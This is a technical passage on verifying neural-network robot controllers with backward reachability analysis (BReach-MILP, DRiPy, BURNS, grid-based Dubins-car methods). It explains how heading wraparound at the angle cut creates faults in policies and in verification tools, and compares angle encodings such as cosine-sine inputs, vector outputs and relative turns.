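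The robot's motion, x + v cos θ, is not linear, so BReach-MILP replaces it with upper and lower bounds made of straight pieces, using the method in *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021). OVERT breaks the formula into single operations (taking the cosine, multiplying by v and adding x) and bounds each curved function separately. Between 120° and 240°, for example, the cosine is convex, so a straight line joining two points on the curve lies above it. A single line across this range is flat at -0.5, which is 0.5 above the cosine's lowest value of -1 at 180°. Two lines that meet on the curve at 180° reduce the largest gap to about 0.12. OVERT places such joints where they minimise the area between the bound and the curve, then moves the bounds apart by a small margin to allow for rounding errors.

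Multiplying v by cos θ needs a trick, because a MILP cannot multiply two variables. OVERT rescales both factors so that they are positive and uses the identity

ab = exp(log a + log b)

which leaves only an addition and functions of one variable, and it knows how to bound those.

Next, BReach-MILP computes a box around the backreachable set without using the network. If the robot can drive in any direction at up to √2, the highest speed in the steering field, every state that can reach the square [-1, 1]² in one step lies in [-2.41, 2.41]². This box is far too large to describe the policy's behaviour, but it limits the region that the later steps have to cover. The algorithm recomputes the bounds on the motion for this smaller region, where they can be tighter.

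The third step adds the network. Its weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need attention. Let z be the input of one ReLU and t = max(0, z) its output, and suppose z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The following constraints, with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, describe the ReLU exactly:

- t ≥ 0
- t ≥ z
- t ≤ uδ
- t ≤ z - l(1 - δ)

If δ = 1, the last constraint becomes t ≤ z. Together with t ≥ z, this forces t = z, and since t ≥ 0, the input z can't be negative. If δ = 0, the third constraint becomes t ≤ 0. Together with t ≥ 0, this forces t = 0, and since t ≥ z, z can't be positive. For example, with l = -2, u = 3 and z = 1, δ = 0 would require t to be at most 0 and at least 1, so the solver has to choose δ = 1, which gives t = 1.

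The ground robot's network has 30 ReLUs, so it needs up to 30 of these variables. A ReLU whose input never changes sign within the box needs no δ. Thirty variables have about a billion combinations, but a solver can rule out large groups of them at once. For larger networks the growing number of combinations is a serious obstacle, since checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete.

The solver then looks for states that lie in the backreachable box and whose next state, according to the bounds on the motion, can be in the target. It finds the smallest and largest x among them, and the smallest and largest y. These four numbers define a box that contains the whole backprojection set. (The formulas for this step in Rober and colleagues' paper have "min" and "max" the wrong way round, but their listing of the algorithm has them right.)

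Finally, the box becomes the new target and the algorithm starts again. Each step back takes four optimisation problems for the backreachable box and four for the backprojection box, so nine steps take 72.

### Reading the boxes

When a run finishes, it makes sense to first check whether any box overlaps the starting region. None did for the ground robot, but the positions of the boxes give more information than this check alone.

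If the policy followed the steering field exactly, a robot at x > 0 would end its step beyond x = 1, so the first box should end at about x = 0. A box that extends to x = 2 must contain a state from which the robot moves a full unit to the left.

The same reasoning applies to each later box. To enter the previous box from one unit beyond its right edge, the robot must move one unit left, which at a speed of about 1 requires a heading close to π. So if the boxes advance away from the obstacle by about one unit per step, the policy is commanding the robot to drive towards the obstacle from somewhere near the leading edge.

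BReach-MILP encodes the network exactly, which strengthens this conclusion. When the solver maximises x, it also returns the state where it found the maximum and the command there. That command matches the real network's output up to the solver's numerical tolerance. If the bounds on the motion are tight, any remaining looseness could move the edge a little too far, but not by a whole unit per step. It remains uncertain whether the robot goes on to collide.

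Anyone running such an analysis can read the heading from the solver's answer instead of inferring it from a plot. They can also skip the boxes and use the solver to check the network alone. Behind the obstacle, the field's headings are always within 45° of due right, so the query could be whether the network outputs a heading between 120° and 240° for any state with x between 1 and 6 and y between -6 and 6. This needs the ReLU constraints and a few limits on x, y and θ, but no bounds on the motion. In principle it finds a transition band of any width, and an answer of "no such state" would prove that the network outputs no such heading anywhere in the region. Sidrane and colleagues call such queries feasibility problems and use them on complete closed-loop systems.

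### Checking the boxes by simulation

Rober and colleagues confirmed the collisions by simulating samples from the first box. This can confirm a collision even if only a small part of the box is dangerous.

Suppose the band is 0.01 wide, as in the earlier calculation, but slopes, so that its centre rises from y = 0 at x = 1 to y = 0.2 at x = 2. The states that collide in one step still form a strip about 0.003 high on average. But a box's sides must be horizontal and vertical, so the box around the strip is about 0.2 high, and only about one state in 60 inside it leads to a collision. The box is still well worth searching, because about 180 random samples from it would give a 95% chance of hitting at least one such state, compared with about 130,000 from the whole training square.

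If none of the samples collides, the box may exist only because the bounds are loose, or the dangerous strip may be too thin for the samples to detect. A good next step is to simulate the states that the solver returned. These lie on the edge of the box, where a small error in the motion can determine whether the robot collides or narrowly misses, so a tester should also try states slightly further in.

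Confirming collisions from starts in the first box doesn't show that starts in the later boxes also lead to collisions. The second box contains the states that lead into the first box, including those that miss the dangerous strip inside it. In the example with the sloping band, a robot may start at x = 2.5, drive left into the first box and land just above the strip. There the policy gives it a correct heading, and it drives away. The second box still has to include this start because the robot entered the first box.

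The first box and its samples show that the ground robot can collide in one step, but not how many of the states in the ninth box collide in nine steps, or whether any do. Random samples would rarely find such long routes to a collision, so the tester has to bisect on where each step lands or tighten the analysis.

### Single steps and linked steps

The concrete approach is to take one step at a time and draw a new box after each. It is fast, but each box becomes the target for the next step, so the harmless states in it add more harmless states to the next box, and the error compounds. This is called the wrapping effect, and it is unrelated to angle wraparound.

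The symbolic approach links several steps in one problem. To go back three steps, it writes down the constraints for all three and requires the final state to be in the target:

x₁ = f(x₀), x₂ = f(x₁), x₃ = f(x₂), x₃ in X_T

(In practice, the bounds on the motion replace f.) The robot's intermediate states must now lead to the target, not just lie in an intermediate box. In the sloping-band example, this would exclude the robot that lands just above the strip, if the bounds on the motion were tight enough. Each step requires another copy of the network, so over nine steps the ground robot's 30 whole-number variables become 270.

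Hybrid-symbolic analysis compromises by taking several concrete steps, then one symbolic step across all of them to tighten the last box. Rober and colleagues found that nine concrete steps were accurate enough to certify the ground robot. They also tried a different target with a symbolic step after every third concrete one, and the resulting boxes were visibly tighter.

They measured the benefit of linking steps on a simpler system with linear motion, where a small neural network controls a position and a velocity. With separate steps, the last box's excess area was 24.5 times the area of the smallest possible box. Linking the steps reduced this to 4.7 times, in practically the same computing time. That comparison used linear programs, which are much faster to solve than MILPs, so linking steps would add more computing time for the ground robot.

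For the ground robot, then, the looseness has these sources:

- The straight-line bounds on the motion are not exact. Using more pieces tightens them but makes the optimisation slower.
- The true sets are not boxes. They may be slanted, curved or in several parts.
- Each concrete step passes the error of its box on to the next.
- If the solver runs out of time, the analysis has to use the best bound it has proved so far, which may be well outside the true optimum.

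The linear version of the robot has another source of imprecision, because its analysis replaces the network with linear upper and lower bounds computed by a method called CROWN. These bounds are loose over a large region, so the algorithm divides the region into parts. For a six-dimensional drone model, Rober and colleagues reduced the computing time from 1,365 seconds with a uniform grid to 28 seconds by splitting only where a split could still tighten the result.

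### What the certificate covers

A certificate from this kind of analysis holds only for one trained network, one model of the motion, one starting region and one number of steps. An engineer who retrains the network, even on the same data, has to run the analysis again.

The model in the ground robot's certificate leaves out disturbances such as wheel slip, wind and errors in the measured position. It also describes the robot only at whole steps. For example, a robot that drives in a straight line from (-1.1, 0.5) to (-0.5, 1.1) in one step cuts through the corner of the avoid set, but the analysis would not count this as a collision because both endpoints are outside the set. Making the avoid set larger than the real obstacle is a simple protection.

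The wraparound fault lies off the robot's normal routes. To find a fault like this, an engineer should either use a large starting region that includes places the robot is not supposed to be, or look at the boxes even when the check passes.

Some certificates extend to any number of steps. Rober and colleagues prove that if the first box lies entirely inside the avoid set, all the later ones do too, which means that no state outside the obstacle leads into it. They use this result for the drone. The ground robot can't meet the condition because its boxes extend well outside the obstacle. The fault therefore rules out extending the guarantee this way, although the nine-step certificate still holds.

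### Tighter sets since 2022

Much of the later work is on making the backward sets smaller. DRiPy, an algorithm by Akinwande and colleagues, computes a box, uses that box as the operating region, recomputes the bounds on the motion inside it and solves the problem again. The smaller region gives tighter bounds, which give a smaller box, and the algorithm repeats these steps until the improvement is negligible. On a model of an aircraft's attitude with six state variables, the final sets were more than 2,900 times smaller than those from the 2022 approach, partly because the older method often reached the time limit. On an easy benchmark, the older method was faster, and its sets were slightly tighter than DRiPy's were before the repetitions.

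The same paper combines the two directions of analysis in a strategy called FaBRIC. It runs the forward analysis for the first part of the journey and the backward analysis from the avoid set for the rest. If no forward set overlaps the avoid set and the last forward set doesn't overlap any backward set, the system is safe. For a vehicle model with 50 steps, using 47 forward steps and 3 backward ones cut the safety check for the largest network from 2,928 seconds to 409. With the ground robot, the forward part would have to end before robots on the two branches drew level with the obstacle.

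A state may lead into the obstacle under some disturbances and miss it under others. A safety check has to include such a state, but a proof of reaching a goal has to exclude states that reach it only under some disturbances. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a short earlier version of the work, used one definition for both purposes, which required every possible next state to lie in the target. Taken literally, this would leave out states that hit the obstacle only sometimes, although the optimisation problem in the paper does include them. The later paper defines two sets, one for states that may reach the target and one for states that must.

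Other groups have replaced the single box with more flexible shapes. *Hybrid Zonotope Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2024) uses hybrid zonotopes, which combine continuous and yes-or-no variables and can represent sets with several separate parts. They could follow a slanted transition band much more closely than a box.

*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) covers the set with many small pieces of the input space. For each piece, the algorithm computes linear lower and upper bounds on the network's output. If the upper bound meets the target condition everywhere in the piece, the whole piece belongs to the set. If the lower bound violates the condition everywhere, the algorithm discards the piece. Otherwise, it splits the piece where it expects the gap between the bounds to shrink most. One run produces both an over-approximation and an under-approximation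 of the set.

The method requires networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials instead of ReLUs. Polynomials are also continuous, so a Bernstein network trained on the same headings would still have a transition band at the wraparound. The guarantees apply only to the network analysed. In one test, that network was a linearised stand-in for a simulated running robot, and Albool and Shoukry compared the two by experiment, without a proof.

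### Proving a collision

Under-approximations can turn a suspected fault into a proven region of collisions. Sidrane and Tumova (2026), in *BURNS*, developed a method for nonlinear systems with neural controllers, which they use to prove that a robot reaches a goal. It starts with a sample state that reaches the goal in k steps, and then looks for the nearest state that doesn't:

minimise ε, subject to ‖x - x_sample‖ ≤ ε and fᵏ(x) outside the goal

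Every state closer to the sample than this minimum must reach the goal, so the ball around the sample lies inside the true set. The method also replaces f with bounds on the motion, which allow more next states than the real motion does. The search may therefore include failures that can't occur, which can make the ball smaller than necessary, but it can't miss a real failure, so the ball is never too large.

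If the avoid set replaced the goal, the same calculation would give a ball of states that all lead to a collision. Sidrane and Tumova don't use it this way, but the mathematics doesn't depend on whether the target is desirable. For the ground robot, in a band 0.01 wide, the colliding strip at x = 1.5 is only about 0.0034 high, so no ball there could have a radius above 0.0017, and covering the strip would take hundreds of them.

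A single simulated collision also proves that the fault exists and takes much less computation, but a region of starting states that all lead to a collision shows how large the fault is. Dividing the region's area by the area of all possible starting states gives a guaranteed minimum for the collision probability under uniform sampling.

*BURNS* assumes that one can draw a first sample from the true set, which is difficult if that set is thin. When Akinwande and colleagues reimplemented the method, it failed to produce a usable set on their two harder benchmarks, even with up to 50 million samples on one of them. Their own methods sample inside the over-approximation. One of them, CRISP, fits the largest box it can inside the convex hull of the successful samples, then runs a forward analysis to confirm that the whole box reaches the target. If the check fails, it searches again within the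 rejected box. CRISP succeeded on all the benchmarks but took about an hour and a half on each of the aircraft controllers.

CRISP would probably work poorly on a slanted transition band, because a box with horizontal and vertical sides fits badly into a thin diagonal strip. Splitting the band into short sections first would help.

Backward sets can also guide the choice of commands. *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability* (Zhang, Winn and colleagues, 2025) computes an under-approximation of the backward set for a goal, then uses it to find a sequence of commands that reaches that goal.

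### Verification during training

All these methods check a finished network, so if the check fails, the engineer has to change something and train again. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, put the check inside the training loop. At each iteration they use CROWN to compute boxes around the forward reachable sets, then calculate the loss from them. The loss rises if a box overlaps an obstacle, is centred far from the goal or is very large. The bounds are differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so ordinary gradient-based training can reduce the loss.

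In one test, a vehicle had to reach a goal past two obstacles. The trained network did so in 24 steps, and all 24 boxes stayed clear of the obstacles, which proves safety for that starting region. Two policies trained with a high and a low penalty on box size drove almost identically, but the high-penalty policy had much tighter boxes, so a fast verifier could check it.

Because the penalties only encourage safety, training can end with a network that still violates the specification, as Chaudhury and colleagues note. The final check is therefore still necessary. That check also runs forward, so it would have the usual difficulty with a starting region from which some robots pass an obstacle on one side and some on the other.

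Training of this kind might avoid some wraparound faults, since the loss depends on where the robot goes and not on example headings. Commands of 0.1 and 6.383 radians move the robot identically, so they would receive the same loss, and the network would have no numerical jump to learn. But on a loop where the heading makes a full turn, a continuous network that outputs a single angle would still have to be wrong somewhere.

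*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) instead uses backward reachable sets to guide the training of a network that follows a reference path. It first constructs a sequence of these sets along the path, allowing for disturbances and the error of a linearised model.

Verification methods have improved, but so far researchers have not paid more attention to angles. Akinwande et al. and Chaudhury et al. both test vehicles whose state includes a heading, and neither paper discusses wraparound. Their models add each turn to the stored heading and never wrap the result.

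## Reachability analysis when heading is part of the state

The ground robot could drive in any direction at any step, so heading appeared only in its commands. A car has to turn gradually, so where it can go next depends on its current heading, and the heading belongs in the state. The analysis tool then also has to handle the cut, and it can do this incorrectly even if the policy is correct.

The standard example is the Dubins car, which drives at a constant speed v and controls only its turn rate u:

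dx/dt = v cos θ

dy/dt = v sin θ

dθ/dt = u

With v = 1 and u between -1 and 1, the tightest circle the robot can drive has a radius of 1. The state is (x, y, θ), where θ is the heading, and a reachability tool usually gives θ a fixed range, such as [-π, π].

### Two errors at the cut

Suppose the car's heading is 3.1 radians, almost due left, and it turns counter-clockwise at full rate for a tenth of a second. Its heading becomes 3.2 radians, which is more than π, so a tool that treats the heading like any other number places the car outside the domain.

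Some tools count leaving the domain as a failure. This makes sense for positions, but for headings it rules out turning past π, where the value wraps around. For example, suppose a car is at (2, -0.5) with a heading of 3.1, and an obstacle of radius 1.3 is centred at the origin. If the car turns left as hard as it can, it drives in a circle that stays 0.17 units clear of the obstacle. If it goes straight or turns right, it crashes. The only safe manoeuvre takes the heading past π, so the tool wrongly classifies the car's state as unsafe.

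That error is at least conservative, but a tool that works with intervals can make a more dangerous one. Suppose the car's heading is between 3.0 and 3.3 radians, and the software wraps each endpoint separately. The lower end stays at 3.0 and the upper end becomes -2.983, so the lower end is now greater than the upper end. Some code would treat this interval as empty. Code that sorts the endpoints would get [-2.983, 3.0], which covers 343° of the circle and leaves out exactly the 17° between the original endpoints. A safety check on this interval could pass even though the real car would collide.

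### Ways to handle the cut

One remedy is to split the interval at the cut, into [3.0, π] and [-π, -2.983]. The tool analyses both pieces and combines the results, but the number of pieces can grow over many steps. Storing an arc as a starting heading a and a width w avoids the split. A heading θ lies in the arc if (θ - a) mod 2π is at most w. For a = 3.0, w = 0.3 and θ = -3.1, the remainder is 0.183, so the heading is inside the arc.

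Another option is to leave the heading unwrapped. The Dubins car model in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* adds each turn to the heading without wrapping the result. The motion is still correct, but the unwrapped number can cause problems when a goal test or a policy uses it. A goal defined as "heading between -0.1 and 0.1" excludes a car whose heading has reached 6.3, although the car points the right way. A policy trained on headings in [-π, π] has never received 3.2 as an input. If the real robot wraps its heading before passing it to the policy, the analysis must do the same, because otherwise it certifies a controller different from the one on the robot.

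Tools that divide the state space into a grid can join the grid's opposite faces, so that the first heading cell follows the last, but the user often has to request this. *OptimizedDP* (Bui, Giovanis and colleagues, 2022) describes a software library in which the user specifies which dimensions are periodic. For all others, the library by default extrapolates values beyond the edge from those inside. In a tutorial on a similar toolbox, Kuwajerwala and Chen (2020) set up a Dubins car with 41 heading points from -π to π and use a separate argument to mark the third dimension, heading, as periodic. The grid function also runs without that argument, so omitting it may not cause an error message.

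Comparing the results at -π and π is a quick way to notice the omission. In the tutorial's example, the set of states that can reach a target twists like a corkscrew as the heading changes, and the two ends of the corkscrew must match. The set twists because a car facing the target arrives sooner than one that has to turn round first.

### A grid with joined faces

In *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) join the faces of a Dubins car's state space at headings -π and π, and explain why their guarantee still holds. The car's position lies in [-3, 3]² and its heading in [-π, π]. The car must reach a disc of radius 0.5 centred on (2.5, 0) without entering an obstacle of radius 1.3 at the origin. It chooses a turn rate of -1, 0 or 1 every 0.3 seconds.

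The method does not analyse a given policy, as the backprojection sets did. It asks whether any sequence of turns would succeed. Let l(x) be the distance to the obstacle and r(x) the depth inside the target, both negative on the wrong side of the boundary. The value of a state is

V(x) = max over controls and times t of min(γᵗ r(x_t), min over τ ≤ t of γ^τ l(x_τ))

where γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that gives later steps less weight. V is positive exactly when the car can reach the target safely.

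The algorithm computes a lower and an upper bound on V for each grid cell:

1. Simulate one step from the centre of the cell for each turn rate.
2. Draw a cube around the end point that is large enough to contain the end points of all other states in the cell.
3. Record every cell that the cube touches as a possible successor.
4. Update the lower bound using the worst successor and the upper bound using the best, and repeat until the bounds settle.

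If a cell's lower bound is positive, the car can succeed from every state in it. If the upper bound is zero or negative, the car can't succeed from any of them.

The size of the cube depends on a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states under the same command. Cosine and sine never change faster than the angle, so the velocities of two cars given the same command differ by no more than the distance between their states. Over 0.3 seconds, that distance can grow by a factor of at most e^0.3, about 1.35.

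With 120 cells in each dimension, a heading cell has a half-width of π/120, or 0.026, and the cube extends 1.35 times as far, or 0.035, in each direction. The last heading cell is centred on 3.115. A left turn moves its centre to 3.415, which is the same heading as -2.868, so the possible successors are in the fifth and sixth heading cells from the other end of the range. If the grid did not join the two ends of the heading range, this turn would take the car out of the domain, which the method counts as a failure.

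Joining the faces also requires a new measure of distance. Tabbara and colleagues define the distance between two headings as the size of their wrapped difference, and the distance between two states as the largest difference in any dimension. Their proofs rely only on the triangle inequality and the Lipschitz constants, and both still hold. The triangle inequality holds because going from one heading to another by way of a third can't be shorter than going directly.

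The Lipschitz constant still holds because adding 2π to a heading doesn't change the car's motion. For example, two cars at the same position with headings of 3.13 and -3.13 are 0.023 apart along the shorter arc. If -3.13 is rewritten as 3.153, the ordinary bound applies, so after one step the cars are at most 1.35 × 0.023, or 0.031, apart. The functions l and r don't depend on the heading, so their constants also stay the same.

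In the main test, the lower bound was positive in 983,988 of the 1.73 million cells. The team simulated one random state from each of these cells, and every car reached the target safely within the guaranteed time.

A further theorem limits how far the bounds can be from the true value, but it applies only if the car can never leave the domain. To test it, the team also joined the opposite sides of the square, so that a car driving out on the right reappears on the left. They ran 40 combinations of grid size and discount factor, with 50 to 120 cells per dimension and cell radii from 0.063 down to 0.026. The largest gap between the lower and upper bounds was always between 63% and 73% of the theoretical limit. The theorem doesn't cover the main test, because it needs a discount factor below 0.741 and that test used 0.96, but V is still guaranteed to lie between the two bounds there.

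Joining the grid's two heading faces fixes only the wraparound. Tabbara and colleagues point out that the usual grid solvers approximate the value function without bounding the error from the grid, so the sets they compute are not guaranteed to be correct, however fine the grid.

### Learned value functions

Grids become impractical as the number of state variables grows. Tabbara and colleagues' method ran out of memory on a five-dimensional bicycle model. A ten-dimensional grid with 120 cells along each dimension would have about 6 × 10²⁰ cells. A learned value function replaces the grid with a neural network that scores how safe each state is.

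In Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, the score for collision avoidance is the smallest safety margin that the vehicle will have over a fixed period if it steers as well as possible and disturbances are as bad as possible. It satisfies

V(x, k) = min(l(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d), k + 1))

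where k is the time step, u the command and d the disturbance. Training works backwards from the final step, where V equals l.

If such a network receives the heading as a raw number, -π and π are unrelated inputs. The true value is the same at both, so a continuous network could represent it perfectly, which it could not do for a commanded heading. But nothing in the network's structure forces the two outputs to agree. It might return 0.03 at π and -0.03 at -π, which would classify the same car in the same state as both safe and unsafe.

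This can also affect which command the controller chooses. Feng and colleagues' method compares the values of the states the vehicle would reach with the highest and lowest settings of each control. Suppose a car has a heading of 3.1 and can turn by 0.1 either way. The right turn leads to 3.0 and the left turn to -3.083. If the left turn is better by 0.02 but the network's values near -π are 0.05 too low, the method will choose the right turn.

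Feng and colleagues avoid this by giving the network sin θ and cos θ, so both ends of the range become the same input, (0, -1). Their Dubins car network has four state inputs for three state variables. Another test, in which two cars meet in a narrow passage, has 10 state variables and 12 inputs. The oncoming car faces left, so its normal heading is at the cut, the worst place for a raw angle.

In this test, the proposed method succeeded in 99.7% of runs, against at most 3.5% for the two competing methods. The encoding may have helped, but none of the ablations, which removed or changed one part of the method at a time, changed the encoding. Policies can use the same inputs, as in *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026), a study of automated parking.

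Sometimes the heading can be left out. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict whether a humanoid robot can regain its balance. The network's inputs include the torso's roll and pitch but not its heading, which doesn't affect whether the robot falls on level ground.

### The cost of cosine and sine for set-based tools

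A tool that represents sets of states as boxes loses precision if it replaces θ with c = cos θ and s = sin θ. The valid pairs (c, s) lie on the unit circle, but a box around them also contains points off the circle. For headings from 0 to π/2, the box is [0, 1]². It includes (0, 0), which corresponds to a car that isn't moving, and (1, 1), which corresponds to a car moving 41% too fast.

The error can also grow at each step. A turn of 0.3 radians rotates the box, and the tool then has to draw a new upright box around it. For a square box, each side grows by a factor of cos 0.3 + sin 0.3, or 1.25. After ten such turns, the sides are more than nine times as long. An interval of plain angles would shift by 0.3 each time and stay the same width.

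It is therefore often better to keep θ in the state and compute its cosine and sine only where the network uses them. The tool can also add constraints that exclude the impossible corners. In the example, c + s ≥ 1 removes the stationary car, and c + s ≤ 1.414 removes the one that is too fast. Both constraints are linear, so a mixed-integer linear program can include them.

*Efficient Reachable Sets on Lie Groups Using Lie Algebra Monotonicity* (2024) gives a more general method for Lie groups, which are smooth spaces, such as the set of rotations, whose elements can be combined and undone. It computes with intervals in the flat tangent space and maps them onto the group, so every point in the resulting set is a valid state. On the circle, this means describing headings from 3.0 to 3.3 radians as turns of up to 0.15 radians either way from 3.15.

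### Shifting the cut

When an analysis reports danger near the cut, the fault may be in the policy or in the analysis. An engineer can find out which by moving the tool's cut and rerunning the analysis, for example with headings in [0, 2π) instead of [-π, π). The engineer must also convert the starting region and the target to the new range. The policy must still receive headings in the range it was trained on, because otherwise the test changes the robot as well as the analysis.

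The choice of cut has no physical meaning, so the result shouldn't change. If the dangerous region moves with the tool's cut, the analysis is at fault. If it stays, it may come from the policy or from a real limit of the car, such as its turning circle. Simulating the policy from the flagged states shows whether it really collides, and retraining it with a different cut helps to find the cause:

| Cause of the dangerous region | Move only the tool's cut | Retrain the policy with a different cut |
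|---|---|---|
| The tool mishandles the cut | Region moves | Region stays near the tool's cut |
| The policy has learned a jump at its own cut | Region stays | Region moves or disappears |
| The car cannot avoid the obstacle | Region stays | Region stays |

On a grid, the cut should move by a whole number of cells. With 120 heading cells, half a turn is exactly 60 cells, so the cells cover the same states in both runs and the results should agree up to rounding. If the cut moves by a fraction of a cell, the cell boundaries change, which may cause small differences in the results.

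The check works only if the car's headings reach the cut in at least one of the runs. If a car always points roughly to the right, moving the cut from due left to straight up doesn't change the result, even if the tool is faulty. So one run should have the cut in the middle of the car's headings, and the other should have it as far from them as possible.

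## Changing how headings are encoded in inputs, outputs and losses

Retraining a policy with a different cut helps identify a wraparound fault, but near an obstacle it usually only moves the fault. To remove it, an engineer has to change how headings are encoded in the network's inputs or outputs, or how training measures error in the outputs. Changing one of these doesn't fix a fault in another. For example, the ground robot's policy takes in a position and outputs a heading, so a better encoding for input headings wouldn't help.

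### Cosine and sine as inputs

A policy that observes a heading θ can receive cos θ and sin θ instead. This adds one input, and headings just either side of the cut become nearly identical inputs. The encoding roughly preserves distances, which raw angles do not. Flores Alvarez and colleagues show that if two angles are δ apart along the shorter arc, their encoded points are between 64% and 100% of δ apart.

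The team measured the effect on MiNI-Q, their small four-legged robot, which can walk upright or upside down because its leg joints rotate freely. Of the policy's 86 inputs, 64 are sines and cosines. Sixteen of these describe the target posture, and the other 48 describe how far the joints were from it at the last three time steps. The team trained a second policy with raw angles instead of these sines and cosines and compared the two policies in simulation.

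| | Cosine-sine inputs | Raw angles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of commanded forward speed, upright | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Share of commanded forward speed, upside down | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Share of commanded turning speed | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Average time to recover after a drop | 6.9 s | 9.7 s |

Recovery times were capped at 10 seconds, so with raw angles the robot probably hit the cap in most drops. The reward measured posture errors by wrapped differences in both cases, so any real difference between the two cases must have come from the raw inputs alone.

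Walking upside down may have suffered most because it puts hip angles near the cut. To invert a posture, the software replaces a hip angle a with π - a, so an angle near zero becomes one near π, where the cut lies. The team did not test this explanation.

They also trained only one policy per variant, so some of the difference could be chance, although a fall from 1.00 to 0.21 is large. The angles they tested were joint angles rather than headings. A leg joint that works close to the cut may cross it at every stride, while a vehicle's heading crosses it only when the vehicle turns through one direction. Raw headings might therefore do less harm on average than raw joint angles, but still cause bad failures in that direction.

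Cosine and sine also discard the number of full turns, so 10° and 370° become the same pair. This is right for steering, but a robot that trails a cable needs a separate count of its turns.

A network that receives (cos θ, sin θ) but has to return θ as a single number must still be wrong at some heading. The encoding also does not smooth out jumps in the desired behaviour. For example, MiNI-Q's target posture switches between upright and inverted when the robot rolls past its side, and the reward penalises each crossing to discourage the robot from rocking back and forth.

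### A cosine-sine pair as output

The network outputs two numbers (c, s), which training compares with (cos θ, sin θ). The function atan2(s, c) converts them into a heading. With this encoding, the training headings on the two sides of the x-axis behind the ground robot's obstacle average to due right instead of due left.

The output vector rarely has a length of exactly 1, and the same error shifts the heading more when the length r is small. If the output is off by e at right angles to its direction, the heading is off by arctan(e/r), or about e/r radians when e is much smaller than r. An error of 0.05 shifts the heading by 2.9° if r = 1, by 14° if r = 0.2 and by 45° if r = 0.05. If the error is longer than the vector, the resulting heading can be in any direction.

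Short vectors occur where neighbouring training examples disagree. The midpoint of two unit vectors separated by an angle d has length cos(d/2). For the steering field, this is 0.99 at (1.5, 0), 0.79 at (-5, 0) and zero at (-2, 0), where the robot has to choose between opposite directions. The length r can therefore serve as a warning. If the network is averaging two headings and r is below 0.5, the headings are more than 120° apart, and the controller could stop or switch to a simpler rule. A long vector doesn't prove that the heading is good, especially far from the training data.

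A vector of length zero has no direction, but most software returns 0 for atan2(0, 0) without an error, which would send the ground robot due right. The code should check for very short vectors before converting them to angles.

Some networks divide the pair by its length in their last layer, so that the output always has length 1. *A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schuck, Samy and Schoellig, 2025) notes for quaternions that this operation is smooth everywhere except at zero. After the division, the length can no longer serve as a warning. Training also weakens where the heading error Δ is largest, because the squared error becomes 2 - 2 cos Δ, and its slope, 2 sin Δ, approaches zero as Δ approaches 180°. A loss on the undivided pair avoids this problem.

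In reinforcement learning, a new policy network usually starts with outputs close to zero, where tiny differences between outputs produce completely different directions. Schuck and colleagues saw this in simulated drones, which crashed early in training when their policies used quaternions or rotation matrices. The drones learned much faster when a constant was added to the output so that a network output of zero meant no rotation. For a relative heading written as a cosine-sine pair, the corresponding constant is (1, 0).

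The other complication is the random noise that the policy adds to its outputs to explore. Noise of size σ turns the heading by about σ/r, where r is the vector's length, so a policy can make its headings less varied by making the vector longer. Some algorithms give a bonus for random actions, which they usually calculate from σ alone. In that case, a longer vector reduces exploration without reducing the bonus.

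The pair (s, c) makes some properties easier to verify. A heading lies between 120° and 240° exactly when c is negative and |s| is at most 1.73 times |c|. These constraints are linear, so a solver can search for such outputs without using atan2. To follow the robot's motion, however, the verifier has to bound c/r and s/r, and those bounds become useless if r may be close to zero.

### Velocity components

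A policy can also output the velocity vector (v cos θ, v sin θ), as the linear version of the ground robot did. These two numbers encode both speed and heading, with no cut where the angle wraps around.

The rule for errors is the same, with the speed in place of r. An error of 0.05 changes the heading by at most about 3° at a speed of 1, but can change it by more than 25° at a speed of 0.1. This hardly matters for a robot that can move in any direction, because its position is still off by at most 0.05 after one second. But a robot that has to turn before it drives may swing back and forth while barely moving, so its controller should ignore the heading below some minimum speed.

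An output of zero here commands the robot to stop, which is why, in the earlier run from (-5, 0), the robot slowed to a stall in front of the obstacle instead of shuttling back and forth.

This encoding is also the easiest to verify. The next position is the old position plus the output, so the tool needs no bounds on cosines or products. But it suits only robots that can follow such a command. A car can't move sideways, so its model has to include the turn it makes first.

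### Turns relative to the current heading

A policy for a car usually outputs a turn, as a turn rate or as the wrapped difference between the desired and current headings. This moves the cut from a fixed compass direction to directly behind the robot, where the wrapped difference jumps.

If the ground robot had a heading sensor and used this encoding, the fault would remain only when the robot faced the wrong way. At (1.5, 0), behind the obstacle, a robot facing right would need to turn by 0.11 or -0.11 radians. The midpoint of these turns is zero, so it would drive straight on to safety. A robot facing left would need to turn by -3.03 radians just above the axis and by 3.03 just below it. The midpoint is again zero, but this robot would drive straight into the obstacle.

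Many robots can turn only a little in each step. If the limit is 30°, the outputs stay between -30° and 30° and never reach the cut at 180°. But the robot must still choose between left and right when the target is directly behind it. The training examples then contain both +30° and -30°, which average to zero, so the robot drives straight ahead, away from its target. Only a mechanism that commits to one side, such as hysteresis, solves this.

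Small changes are also easier to learn because they cover a narrow range of values. Pavllo, Feichtenhofer and colleagues (2019) point this out for predicted body movements in *Modeling Human Motion with Quaternion-based Neural Networks*, and add that such predictions generalise worse over long sequences because the errors accumulate. If every predicted turn is 1° too large, the heading is 50° off after 50 steps. A robot that measures its heading at each step avoids this because each command starts from the true heading. A robot that plans many steps at once can express every planned heading as a change from the starting heading instead of from the previous step.

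This makes verification harder because the heading becomes part of the state. The analysis gains a dimension, and the verifier itself now has to handle the cut where the angle wraps around.

### Angle bins

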